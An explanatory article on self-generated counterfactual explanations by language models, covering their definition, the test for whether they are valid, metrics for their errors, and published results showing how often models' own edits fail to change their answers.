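# Misleading counterfactual explanations by language models and what they lead human inspectors to believe

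## What is a self-generated counterfactual explanation?

A self-generated counterfactual explanation is a language model's description of how its input would have had to differ for it to decide otherwise. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives a clinical example. A model reads that a 60-year-old man has a systolic blood pressure of 135 mmHg and predicts that he is at high risk of heart disease. A clinician asks what change to the patient's details would have led it to predict low risk, and the model replies that a systolic blood pressure of 110 mmHg would have.

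A reply like this is attractive because the clinician learns that the model takes blood pressure into account, and may notice a flaw if the model names something that shouldn't matter. But the reply may be false, and anyone with access to the model can check by giving it the same description with 110 in place of 135.

A counterfactual explanation of a decision is a changed version of the input that would have led to a different decision. It is a self-generated counterfactual explanation (SCE) if the model that made the decision also writes the changed version. The decision boundary is the dividing line, in the space of possible inputs, where the model's decision changes. If only blood pressure varies and the prediction changes once, the boundary is a single blood pressure reading.

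The clinician in this example is an inspector, a person who reads a model's explanation to judge how the model decides. The inspector's picture of how the model decides is called a mental model, and it shows in the inspector's predictions of what the model will do. After reading the reply, the clinician might expect the model to predict low risk for a similar man at 108 and high risk for one at 125. The second expectation goes beyond the evidence, because even if the reply is true, the boundary could lie anywhere between 110 and 135, including above 125.

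### From possible worlds to automated decisions

The idea behind such explanations comes from philosophy. In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) analysed sentences of the form "if A were true, C would be true" by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. He counted a world as closer the more similar it is overall to the actual one. Provided there is a set of closest worlds where A holds, the sentence is true when C holds in every world in that set. In the closest worlds where the patient's blood pressure is 110, he is still 60 and male. The model's reply is true if the model predicts low risk in those worlds.

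Lewis deliberately left the ranking of worlds vague, and critics soon challenged this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives an example from Kit Fine: if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. This seems true, but a world where the button malfunctions and life goes on is far more like ours than a world in ruins, so an ordinary judgement of similarity makes the sentence false. Finding the closest alternative therefore requires first specifying what counts as close.

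*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) applied counterfactuals to automated decisions. At the time, lawyers disagreed about whether EU data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of such decisions. In the paper's standard example, a bank's software refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000, but would have granted it at £45,000. The applicant can use this information to understand the refusal, contest it or plan a new application, without knowing how the software works internally.

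Their procedure runs in the opposite direction to Lewis's. Lewis starts from a supposition and works out what would follow from it. Wachter and colleagues start from the outcome that the applicant wants and search for the smallest departure from the facts that would bring it about. Write x for the original input, x′ for a changed input, f for the model, y′ for the desired output and d for a measure of distance between inputs. The algorithm looks for the x′ that minimises

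λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term grows as the model's output gets further from the target, and the second grows as the changed input gets further from the original. The algorithm raises the weight λ step by step until the output is close enough to the target.

Which counterfactual a search finds depends heavily on how distance is measured, even for the same model and input. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, the search using plain squared distance lowered the grade average to 1.5 and barely changed the exam score. When the distance was adjusted for how widely each feature varies, the search kept the grade average at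 3.1 and lowered the exam score to 34.

The experiment also showed a limit of single counterfactuals. For Black students, the search changed race to "white" along with the exam score, which revealed that the prediction depended on race. For white students, it did not change race. Wachter and colleagues warn against concluding from such a case that race was irrelevant, since one counterfactual reveals only some of the facts on which a decision depends. Likewise, an inspector who sees only the blood pressure reply cannot conclude that the patient's age and sex were irrelevant.

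A counterfactual explanation can also be correct when the decision it explains rests on a false belief about the world. Wachter and colleagues imagine someone who trusts a person because she is a Capricorn. It may be true that he would not have trusted her otherwise, and this is a fact about him. Similarly, the reply about 110 mmHg is a claim about the model. Whether lowering this patient's blood pressure would protect his heart is a medical question, and the reply is useful as advice only to the extent that the model is right about medicine.

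*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of research on explanation in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, is the usual source for the claim that people find explanations of this kind helpful. Miller concludes that people want to know why an event happened rather than another they had expected, and rarely want all of its causes. He calls explanations of why one thing happened rather than another contrastive. They are also easier to give than a full list of causes. To explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", it is enough to point to the six legs, even though other insects have six legs too. Miller also reports the psychologist Fritz Heider's view that people seek explanations to form a stable model of a person or thing, which they can use for prediction and control. Such a model is close to an inspector's mental model.

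Miller's review is good evidence that people want contrastive explanations, but only indirect evidence that they want counterfactual ones. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) points out that a contrastive explanation clarifies the difference between two outcomes, while a counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the input that would lead to another outcome. These are distinct when there are several possible outcomes. When there are only two, as in the heart disease example, asking "why high rather than low?" is nearly the same as asking "what would have made it low?"

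### When the model writes the counterfactual itself

A search like the one Wachter and colleagues describe runs the model on each candidate and checks the output before returning an answer. Methods for text work similarly. According to Mayne and colleagues, they typically swap keywords, such as "great" for "terrible" in a film review, and test whether each swap changes the decision.

A language model asked for an SCE usually skips all of this and writes one changed input, with a claim that its decision on that input would have been different. The claim is a prediction of the model's own behaviour, and the inspector receives it untested.

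The method still has advantages. It does not require the researcher to run an optimisation, and it works with models that outsiders can reach only through a text interface. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) also sets out an argument that the model is well placed to explain itself. In earlier work, a separate model often wrote the counterfactuals, sometimes after training on explanations by people who had no insight into the classifier. When one model both decides and explains, the same weights produce both outputs, so the model could in principle consult or simulate its own decision process.

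Madsen and colleagues point out that a model would also give consistent answers, without any self-knowledge, if it imitated people well enough both when it decides and when it explains. A correct SCE is therefore weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks.

### The three-step test

Because an SCE is a prediction, researchers can test it. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, set the procedure out formally, and an example from Madsen and colleagues shows how it goes:

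1. The model decides. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, reads the résumé of a biology graduate and answers "no" when asked whether the candidate suits a senior software engineering post.
2. The model writes an SCE. Asked for an edit of at most five words after which it would answer "yes", it changes the degree to computer science.
3. The model decides again. In a new conversation it receives the edited résumé with the original question, and answers "yes".

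The SCE is valid because the model gave the decision it had predicted. The other standard for judging SCEs is minimality, which is how close the edit comes to the smallest one that would have produced that decision.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues report a case in which the SCE failed. Llama 3.1 correctly answered 16 to a school arithmetic problem about the weight of a care package. The researchers then asked it to revise the problem so that its answer would become 25, and it raised the first quantity of jelly beans from two pounds to three. When they gave it the revised problem afresh, it answered 26 instead of 25. The correct answer is 22, but the SCE would have passed if the model had wrongly answered 25, because the test checks only whether the revision produces the model's intended answer.

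The third step needs a fresh conversation. Madsen and colleagues explain that if the earlier exchange is still in the context, the model may give the opposite decision only because someone has just asked it to produce an input with that result. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues ran this step with and without the earlier exchange and found that including it had a large effect on the model's answer. An inspector who pastes the changed input into the same chat therefore learns little from getting the promised decision.

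Madsen and colleagues note that one failed test does not prove a model is incapable of writing a valid SCE, since another wording of the request or another sample from the same model might have produced one. They still treat a single failing prompt as a serious problem, because ordinary users ask in whatever words occur to them and many will not check the reply.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

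Madsen and colleagues call an SCE faithful if it passes the test. In a broader sense, which is more useful here, faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what determined the model's decision. Validity does not guarantee faithfulness in this sense. Suppose the model in the heart disease example had made the patient 30 years younger as well as lowering his blood pressure. The prediction might well have changed to low risk, but the clinician would still not know which change had mattered.

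Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people, whether or not it is faithful. The reply about blood pressure is plausible to clinicians because they know that high blood pressure is a risk factor, but it would be just as plausible if the model had based its decision on age alone.

A faithful explanation can also be hard to accept. Madsen and colleagues mention a hiring system at Amazon. The company found in 2018 that the system counted membership of a "women's chess club" against an applicant but counted membership of a "chess club" in the applicant's favour. A counterfactual that deleted the word "women's" would have been faithful to that system. Few people would regard the deletion as a good reason to hire someone, which is why an inspector would want to see the explanation.

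Plausibility and faithfulness can conflict. Miller observes that if the purpose of an explanation is to win a person's trust, a convincing explanation may serve better than the true cause, even though the person wanted to understand the decision. Madsen and colleagues consider convincing but wrong explanations dangerous because they give people unwarranted confidence in a model. An inspector who only reads the explanation is judging its plausibility, and has to compare it with what the model does to learn anything about its faithfulness.

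### Counterfactuals as explanations and as tests

Researchers also use changed inputs to find out what a reader has learned from an explanation. They show the reader a model's decision and its explanation, then ask the reader to predict the model's answer to a new input. This input, which the researchers choose, is called a test counterfactual. An explanation's counterfactual simulatability is how well readers predict the model's answers to such inputs. The explanation itself need not contain a counterfactual; it may be a list of reasons or a chain of reasoning.

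The model writes the changed input and makes the prediction in an SCE, whereas in a test counterfactual the researcher supplies the input and the reader makes the prediction. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also make this distinction. They cite Yanda Chen and colleagues, who argue that a good explanation should enable users to predict how a model will handle related inputs, and state that their own study of SCEs does not examine whether people can do so.

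SCEs can score well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose the model predicts low risk at 110, which makes its SCE valid, but its boundary is at 130. A clinician who takes 110 for the threshold will wrongly expect high risk at 125. Now suppose the boundary is at 105. The SCE is invalid, but the clinician may still have learned from it that the model predicts lower risk at lower blood pressure, and would then be right about patients at 90 and 160. The share of SCEs that fail the three-step test therefore doesn't tell us how often readers mispredict the model, and accurate predictions by readers don't prove that the model's SCEs are valid.

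## How can such an explanation be wrong, and how is each error measured?

An SCE can mislead an inspector in four ways. The change it describes may not alter the model's decision. The change may alter the decision but be much larger than necessary. It may include an edit to something that played no part in the decision. Even an SCE with none of these faults may leave out other changes that would also have altered the decision. Each error encourages a different false belief, and no single metric detects them all.

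The errors are easy to calculate in an invented version of the heart disease example, where a model predicts risk from age, sex, systolic blood pressure and total cholesterol. The patient is a 60-year-old man with a blood pressure of 135 mmHg and cholesterol of 240 mg/dL, and the model predicts high risk. If his other details stay the same, it predicts high risk at any whole-number blood pressure of 128 or above and low risk at 127 or below. It would also predict low risk at his present blood pressure if his cholesterol fell to 200. His age and sex make no difference to its prediction. The clinician knows none of this and sees only the SCE.

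### A change that does not alter the decision

Suppose the model's SCE is that it would have predicted low risk at a blood pressure of 130. When the clinician enters 130 in a fresh conversation, the model predicts high risk, so the SCE is invalid. A clinician who skips this check will wrongly expect the model to predict low risk for this patient at 130, 129 and 128.

Validity is the share of tested SCEs on which the model gives the target decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos et al., 2026) uses a slightly different score, the flip rate, which counts an SCE as successful if the model's decision changes at all. The two scores are the same when there are only two possible decisions, as in that study, but can differ when there are more. In the arithmetic problem about the care package, the target answer was 25, and the model's answer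 moved from 16 to 26. This SCE would count as a success under the flip rate but as a failure under validity.

Validity scores can also differ in which SCEs they cover. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues separately report how often a model produces a usable SCE, since some replies consist of a punctuation mark or a text much shorter than the original. In one of their tests, a model's validity is higher than the percentage of attempts that produced a usable SCE, so the validity score must leave out the failed attempts. A model that seldom produces a usable SCE could therefore still have high validity.

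Validity measures only whether an SCE works. An SCE of 130, which is 3 mmHg short of a reading that would have worked, counts the same as an SCE of 150, which changes blood pressure in the wrong direction. Because all successes also count the same, a model could score 100% by changing every feature to its healthiest value each time.

### A change far larger than needed

Suppose the model gives 110 as its SCE. This is valid, but a clinician who assumes 110 is the threshold will be wrong about every reading from 111 to 127, and will think the patient was 25 mmHg away from a different prediction when he was only 8 mmHg away.

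To measure how far an SCE overshoots, researchers need a way to add up changes in features with different units. Mayne and colleagues use Gower's distance. For each numerical feature, they take the size of the change and divide it by the feature's full range. A feature with two categories, such as sex, contributes 0 if it stays the same and 1 if it changes. Gower's distance is the average over all p features:

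d(x, x′) = (1/p) · Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / rangeₖ

It runs from 0 for identical inputs to 1 for inputs at opposite extremes on every feature. (The general formula in Mayne and colleagues' appendix is the similarity version, in which identical inputs score 1. The simplified formula that follows it there is the distance.)

If blood pressure in the invented example spans 100 mmHg, an SCE of 110 changes it by 25/100 of its range. The other three features do not change, so the distance is 0.25/4 = 0.0625. The smallest sufficient change lowers blood pressure to 127, which has a distance of (8/100)/4 = 0.02. Excess distance is the difference between these figures:

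0.0625 − 0.02 = 0.0425

The result looks small because Gower's distance averages over all features. In a model with 20 features instead of four, the same overshoot of 17 mmHg would give an excess distance of only 0.0085. This makes it risky to compare excess distances between tasks with different numbers of features.

Measuring excess distance requires knowing the smallest change that would alter the model's prediction, which is unknown for most inputs. Mayne and colleagues therefore built datasets small enough to test every input. Their heart disease dataset combines 11 ages, two sexes, eight blood pressure readings and 11 cholesterol levels, which makes 1,936 possible patients. They asked each model for a prediction on every patient, then used the results to look up whether an SCE was valid and which valid alternative was closest. This method finds the smallest change only among the values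 in the dataset. Blood pressure there moves in steps of 10 mmHg, so for a model with a threshold of 128, the nearest low-risk reading would be 120.

Mayne and colleagues average excess distance over valid SCEs only, and acknowledge that this ignores the invalid ones. This can make a poor set of explanations look good. For example, if a model explains ten identical cases by answering 130 nine times and 127 once, its only valid SCE is perfect, so its mean excess distance is 0, although nine of its ten answers are false. A second model that answers 110 every time has no false answers but a worse mean excess distance, 0.0425. Excess distance is therefore informative only when reported with validity.

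A third metric, exact match, is the share of all SCEs that make a smallest sufficient change. The first model would score 10% and the second 0%. Exact match includes invalid SCEs but gives no partial credit for near misses, so 126 fails just as 110 and 130 do.

The table below shows results for several possible SCEs. The last column gives the number of characters that differ in the written description, a measure that becomes important for ordinary text. The last row assumes that age spans 50 years.

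| Change to the patient | Model's decision | Gower's distance | Excess distance | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure 130 | High risk | 0.0125 | Not counted | 1 |
| Blood pressure 127 | Low risk | 0.02 | 0 | 2 |
| Blood pressure 110 | Low risk | 0.0625 | 0.0425 | 2 |
| Cholesterol 200 | Low risk | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Blood pressure 127, age 52 | Low risk | 0.06 | 0.04 | 4 |

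All these distances depend on the feature ranges. The table uses a cholesterol range of 200 mg/dL, so lowering cholesterol by 40 has a distance of (40/200)/4 = 0.05. If the dataset also included rare patients with extreme levels that widened the range to 600, the distance would be about 0.017. Lowering cholesterol would then be the smallest sufficient change, even though the model and the patient were the same.

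Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that if features are scaled by the data alone, two lenders could give the same applicant different explanations. One lender's data might treat a year in a job as equivalent to $5,000 of income, and another's might treat it as equivalent to $10,000. Barocas and colleagues suggest that for someone who wants to act on an explanation, a better scale would reflect how much money, effort or time that person would need to make each change.

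It is also debatable whether a large change is always an error. Wachter and colleagues note that the smallest change is not always the most helpful to know. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues cite user studies by Delaney and colleagues, in which people who edited misclassified images made larger and more meaningful changes than algorithms did. A patient who wants to stay clear of the threshold might prefer a target of 110 over 127. But 110 is much less informative for an inspector trying to find where the model's decision changes.

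### The size of a change in ordinary text

For most kinds of text, such as film reviews, researchers cannot list every possible input and look up the closest one that would change a model's decision. Those who study SCEs in ordinary text therefore measure how much of the original text remains.

The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues divide it by the length of the longer text so that short and long texts can be compared, and report the result, called normalized edit distance, as a percentage. Kalyvas and colleagues subtract the same fraction from 1 to get a score they call closeness, so a higher score means a smaller edit.

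Edit distance is a poor measure of how much a number has changed. Changing 135 to 127 in the patient's description replaces two characters, and so does changing it to 110. If the description is 100 characters long, both SCEs have a normalized edit distance of 2%, even though the first is the smallest sufficient change and the second overshoots it by 17 mmHg. The invalid SCE of 130 replaces only one character, so it gets a better score than either. Counting whole words instead of characters would give all three the same distance.

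The measure is more useful for film reviews, where a model might replace one adjective or rewrite a paragraph. But if an SCE alters 30% of a review, the score still doesn't show whether replacing a single word would have been enough. Kalyvas and colleagues therefore state that their closeness scores should not be taken as evidence that an SCE is the smallest possible edit. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues report edit distance only for valid SCEs, so their results, like excess distance, exclude the invalid ones.

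Kalyvas and colleagues also measure semantic similarity, which is meant to capture how much of the meaning remains. A separate model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. If a and b are the embeddings of the original and the edited text, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Replacing many words with synonyms would produce a large edit distance but leave semantic similarity high.

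High similarity does not always indicate a good SCE, because some decisions depend on the overall meaning. In a film review, swapping a few opinion words can change a model's decision while most of the content stays the same. Kalyvas and colleagues contrast this with a task in which the model judges how two sentences are logically related. Changing the decision there often requires a different person, action or relationship, so lower similarity may simply reflect the change that was needed. Semantic similarity, like edit distance, compares an SCE only with the original text, so it cannot measure how far the SCE lies from the decision boundary.

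### An edit to something that did not drive the decision

Suppose the model replies that it would have predicted low risk if the patient had been 52 with a blood pressure of 127. This SCE is valid, but only because of the change in blood pressure. The clinician will probably conclude that the model considers the patient's age, and may expect a different prediction for an older man with the same readings.

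The needless edit increases the excess distance, but the score does not show that a needless edit was the cause. This SCE has an excess distance of 0.04, almost the same as the 0.0425 for an SCE of 110, which overshot on a feature that mattered. An inspector who sees only the scores cannot tell whether the model changed an irrelevant feature or changed a relevant one too much.

Under a more direct criterion from *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022), one counterfactual explanation dominates another if both explain the same decision and the first uses only some of the second's variables. The SCE that changes only blood pressure dominates the one that also changes age. This criterion does not measure how far an explanation moves the variables, so it does not replace excess distance.

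An inspector can look for unnecessary edits by undoing them one at a time. If the model still predicts low risk after the age goes back to 60, the change in age was unnecessary. But this test can also flag edits to features that affect the model's decision. Suppose an SCE lowers blood pressure to 110 and cholesterol to 200, and either change alone is enough for a low-risk prediction. Undoing either one would leave the prediction at low risk, so both would look unnecessary.

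For ordinary text, Kalyvas and colleagues introduce a metric called evidence-supported modification precision (ESMP). They use datasets in which people have marked the passages that justify the correct answer. They line up the original text with the SCE, list every replacement, deletion and insertion, and count how many fall inside the marked passages:

ESMP = edits inside marked passages / all edits

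An SCE that makes four edits, three of them inside marked passages, scores 0.75. Kalyvas and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the marked evidence an SCE covers, because that would favour larger edits.

ESMP measures agreement with human reasons, which may differ from the model's. Doctors asked to mark the evidence in the patient's description would probably include his age, a well-known risk factor. The needless change from 60 to 52 would then count in the SCE's favour, even though this model does not use age. The reverse error could occur with Amazon's hiring system. A person asked to mark evidence of ability would not have marked "women's", so an SCE that deleted the word would score 0 even though the system relied on it.

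ESMP also doesn't measure whether the SCE changes the model's decision. The invalid SCE of 130 would score 1 if doctors had marked blood pressure as evidence. When Kalyvas and colleagues asked models to identify the key evidence before editing it, ESMP and closeness rose, but fewer SCEs changed the model's decision. They concluded that the instruction had made the explanations look more like human reasoning but no better at reflecting the models' decisions.

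ESMP is more informative when combined with validity. If an SCE is valid and every edit falls inside a marked passage, at least some of the marked evidence must affect the model's decision, because nothing else changed. If the SCE is invalid, its ESMP shows only that the model and the annotators picked out the same passages.

### A correct counterfactual that leaves out other changes

Finally, suppose the model gives 127 as its SCE. This SCE is valid, has an excess distance of 0, and counts as an exact match. It changes a single feature that the model uses and that doctors would agree matters. But the clinician doesn't know that lowering cholesterol to 200 would also have changed the prediction, and may therefore wrongly expect the model to predict high risk for a patient with a blood pressure of 135 and a cholesterol level of 200.

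The error here is treating a sufficient change as necessary. Lowering blood pressure to 127 is enough to change the prediction, but the prediction can also change without it. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) mathematically distinguishes several types of counterfactual explanation and divides them into necessary and sufficient reasons. It finds that necessary reasons are concise but may not exist, while sufficient reasons always exist but can be very numerous, especially when features can take many values. An SCE usually gives one of these sufficient reasons.

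Barocas and colleagues show how someone can follow an explanation and still fail because it left out a feature. A lender tells an applicant to increase her income and reduce her debt, but does not mention that its model also uses how long she has been in her job. She moves to a better-paid job, which resets her length of employment, and the lender turns her down again. The same could happen to the patient. The explanation that a blood pressure of 127 would change his prediction to low risk assumed that his cholesterol stayed at 240. If his cholesterol rises while he lowers his blood pressure, the model may still predict high risk.

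A selective explanation can also hide an objectionable reason for a decision. Barocas and colleagues warn that counterfactuals designed to suggest easy changes may conceal that a decision depended largely on a fixed characteristic such as race, and may persuade people that the outcome was under their control. US credit law instead requires lenders to give the "principal reasons" for a refusal. Official guidance suggests that lenders can find these by comparing the applicant with the average applicant or the average successful one. This comparison can reveal a serious, hard-to-change weakness that a search for the smallest change would miss.

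A single counterfactual also doesn't show what happens beyond the change it describes. If the model predicts low risk at 127, the clinician is likely to assume that it also does at every lower reading. This is true of the invented model, but the SCE does not establish it. Barocas and colleagues imagine a credit model that favours people with two to four years in their job but not those with five or more. An applicant told that three years would have been enough might wait for five and be rejected. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) notes that people tend to generalise from counterfactuals, though these often concern a single case, and may become overconfident as a result.

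The closest counterfactual depends on how distance is measured, so whoever provides the explanation can pick a measure that favours a convenient counterfactual. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a fictional loan applicant, a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary contract. The model would have approved a man earning €28,000 whose other details were the same, and also a 31-year-old woman earning €26,000 with a permanent contract. The man is closer to the applicant by the number of features that differ (two against three), but the other woman is slightly closer by straight-line distance between rescaled features (1.025 against 1.044). If the lender uses the second measure, it can describe the other woman's profile as the smallest change, and the applicant never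 learns that her gender mattered.

Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it is not the best available by the provider's own criterion. A language model may write an SCE without stating any criterion. The inspector then cannot know why the model mentioned blood pressure instead of cholesterol, and leaving out cholesterol can mislead even if it was not deliberate.

Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, measured how much the choice of counterfactual matters. They compared ten search algorithms on 40 datasets, with two types of model and 200 decisions per dataset and model. Three of their metrics can be worked out for the heart disease example, using one counterfactual that changes only blood pressure and another that changes only cholesterol:

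- Feature disagreement is the share of the features in one explanation that are missing from another. Here it is 100%, since the explanations have no feature in common.
- Relative feature span is the share of all features that appear in at least one explanation. Here it is 2/4, or 50%.
- Relative feature exclusion is the share of all features that are missing from at least one explanation. Here it is 100%, because neither explanation mentions age or sex, and each omits the feature that the other changes.

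Exclusion averaged 99.6% across the 40 datasets, so someone free to choose among the ten algorithms could have kept almost any feature out of the explanation. The same person could also have presented more than half of the features as grounds for the decision, since the average span was 62.1% for one type of model and 63.3% for the other.

These figures need some care. A feature counts towards exclusion if just one of ten explanations omits it, and the total includes features the model hardly uses, which are easy to leave out. Span increases when explanations are long, even if they largely agree. One algorithm changed about 74% of all features in its average explanation. Brughmans and colleagues also found that algorithms designed for realistic counterfactuals had a span 20 to 24 percentage points higher than those that looked only for small changes, which they attribute to longer explanations.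 The type of model made very little difference.

Using a single method does not remove the problem. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) points out that one algorithm can produce several counterfactuals for the same decision, which researchers call the Rashomon effect.

Brughmans and colleagues stress that explanations can disagree without any of them being wrong, because every counterfactual in their comparison does change the model's decision. An SCE may not change it. If a model names blood pressure in one conversation and cholesterol in another, either or both answers may be false, so the inspector has to test each one. The study doesn't show how often SCEs leave out important alternatives, since none of its explanations came from a language model.

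None of the metrics for a single SCE can detect such an omission, because they don't test changes that the SCE leaves out. Researchers would have to search for other changes that work. They could list all such changes if they had a complete table of decisions like the one Mayne and colleagues built. For ordinary text, they can only try more edits, and failing to find an alternative does not prove that none exists.

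## How often does the model's edited text fail to change its answer?

In published tests, the failure rate ranges from almost zero to 100%, depending on the model and the task. A model that rewrites a hostile film review as a friendly one will usually classify the new version as positive. But when a model rewrites an arithmetic problem to produce a particular answer, it rarely gives that answer if shown the new problem in a new conversation.

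### The early results

Earlier checks of whether an explanation was faithful often relied on the model's confidence scores, which many commercial services do not reveal. Madsen and colleagues designed their check to need only the model's answers. They tested two sizes of Llama 2, two sizes of Falcon and one Mistral model, all open models from 2023. The models judged the sentiment of film reviews, answered multiple-choice questions about short passages (two datasets), and decided whether one text follows from another.

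The researchers asked the model to reverse the sentiment of film reviews with as few edits as possible. They tried six wordings of the request with the largest Llama 2 model. Some named the target sentiment, while others only asked for the opposite. Some asked how "you" would classify the text, some asked how "a human" would, and some mentioned neither.

The largest Llama 2 model produced reliable SCEs for film reviews, but not for the multiple-choice questions or the paired texts. Madsen and colleagues also tested two other kinds of explanation, in which the model lists the words that mattered or blanks them out. Even for film reviews, the most faithful kind differed between models: SCEs for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and blanked-out text for the larger Falcon model. The researchers concluded that people should not trust self-explanations in general.

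These findings held across the different wordings. Madsen and colleagues had thought the "you" wording might matter if a model could represent its own behaviour, but there was no sign that asking a model about itself, rather than about people, produces better SCEs.

The test covered only inputs that the model had classified correctly. The researchers asked for an edited version with the opposite of the true label, so if a model had misread a positive review as negative, they would have asked it for a negative version, and it could have passed by returning the review unchanged. Excluding misclassified inputs avoids this problem, but it also removes the model's errors, which an inspector may most want explained.

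### Seven models and six tasks

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues ran a larger test that included cases where the model's original answer was wrong. They set each target relative to the answer the model had given, not the correct one. Their February 2025 preprint covers seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the numerical weights a model learns in training. One, a version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, is a reasoning model, which normally writes out its working before it answers.

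The six datasets cover four kinds of task:

- Sentiment: single-sentence film reviews (SST2), which are positive or negative, and financial posts from Twitter, which are bullish, bearish or neutral.
- Decisions about people: 70 invented scenarios, such as whether to grant someone a loan (DiscrimEval), and descriptions of US census respondents, where the model predicts whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year (FolkTexts).
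- Sentence pairs: the model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither (MGNLI).
- School mathematics: word problems with a whole number as the answer (GSM8K).

The table gives the percentage of usable SCEs that produced the target answer. The first figure in each cell, the validity score, comes from a fresh conversation. The second comes from the same check with the original decision and the request for an SCE still visible to the model.

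| Model | Film reviews | Financial posts | Sentence pairs | Scenarios | Income | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 / 32 | 65 / 35 | 61 / 45 | 33 / 9 | 6 / 19 | 4 / 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 / 86 | 88 / 71 | 87 / 69 | 90 / 77 | 67 / 99 | 13 / 61 |
| Mistral 7B | 84 / 82 | 82 / 94 | 58 / 86 | 86 / 73 | 68 / 99 | 6 / 52 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 98 / 99 | 82 / 100 | 84 / 98 | 84 / 90 | 53 / 99 | 0 / 86 |
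| Gemma 2 9B | 98 / 100 | 86 / 97 | 91 / 91 | 37 / 50 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 21 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99 / 99 | 75 / 92 | 23 / 29 | 84 / 67 | 100 / 100 | 6 / 85 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 92 / 54 | 77 / 96 | 72 / 95 | 84 / 66 | 34 / 50 | 3 / 54 |

For film reviews, validity is above 80% for every model except the small Llama. In mathematics it never exceeds 13%.

Film reviews are an easy case for a model that merely imitates people, since almost any reader would change their verdict if "excellent" became "awful". The edits in the valid SCEs for film reviews were also large, with an average normalized edit distance between 42% and 80%, depending on the model. This is partly because each review is only one sentence long, so changing a few words alters much of the text.

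The income task is closer to the heart disease example, because the model has to weigh several facts about a person and no single word determines the answer. Gemma 2 27B's SCEs were always valid on this task, while the reasoning model's failed about two times in three. An inspector therefore can't infer a model's reliability on one task from its reliability on another, or from a different model's results on the same task.

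Some of these figures are less reliable than they appear. Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on income, but it produced a usable SCE in only about one of 500 attempts (0.2%). Gemma 2 27B scored only 23% on sentence pairs, but this rose to 73% when the researchers raised the temperature (how randomly the model chooses words) from 0 to 0.5. Temperature made little difference for most other combinations of model and task.

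Large edits did not always produce valid SCEs, and small edits could be enough. In the 70 scenarios, Mistral 7B and Mistral Small had similar validity (86% and 84%), but the edit distance of their valid SCEs averaged 32% and 14%, respectively. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also checked whether length could reveal a failed SCE. For film reviews, the average lengths of valid and invalid SCEs differed by 0% to 81%, depending on the model. Their measure ignores which group was longer, so an inspector cannot use it to decide whether to distrust long or short SCEs.

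### Does the mathematics result show a lack of self-knowledge?

The care package problem helps to show what went wrong in mathematics. A box holds two pounds of jelly beans. Brownies triple the weight, two more pounds of jelly beans go in, and gummy worms double the total. If j is the first quantity of jelly beans, the final weight is

2 × (3j + 2) = 6j + 4

With j = 2, this gives 16, the model's original answer. To reach the target of 25, the model changed j to 3, but that gives 22. Given the edited text in a fresh conversation, the model answered 26.

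The model therefore made two errors, one in writing the revised problem and one in solving it. Either could have made the SCE invalid. If the model had changed j to 3.5, the correct answer would have been 25, but the model could still have failed the test by miscalculating.

The test's design made both errors more likely. The researchers chose each target by adding a random whole number from 1 to 10 to the model's original answer. In this problem, the last step doubles the weight, so whole-number quantities of jelly beans always give an even answer. To reach 25, the model had to use a fraction or change one of the multiplications. A person asking the model to explain itself would probably not choose such an awkward target.

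The model also could not show its working, because the instructions told it to give only the final answer as an integer, with no other words. Language models often do arithmetic much better when they can write out intermediate steps, so some of the failures probably reflect poor mental arithmetic rather than a false picture of how the model decides. The reasoning model does produce written reasoning, but its validity was only 3%, and the preprint does not explain how the researchers treated that reasoning.

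It is hard to say how much of the failure this accounts for, because the preprint does not report how often the models solved the original problems. If a model solved 40% of such problems without working, and all its revised problems were mathematically correct, about 40% of its SCEs would be valid. Errors in the last step alone could explain a validity of 6% only if the model got nearly all the problems wrong. Researchers could separate the two errors by calculating the correct answer to each revised problem, and by repeating the test with working allowed.

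The mathematics task also has a stricter standard of success than the others. Film reviews have only one alternative to the original answer, so any switch between positive and negative counts. In mathematics, the model has to produce one exact number, so an answer of 24 or 26 fails just like an unchanged answer of 16. This difference accounts for some of the gap between 0–13% in mathematics and more than 80% for most models on film reviews.

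Failed SCEs can still do harm, whatever caused the error, because an inspector who reads that the model would answer 25 gets false information about the model. But the result is much better evidence that models are unreliable at this task, under these conditions, than that they lack knowledge of their own decisions in general.

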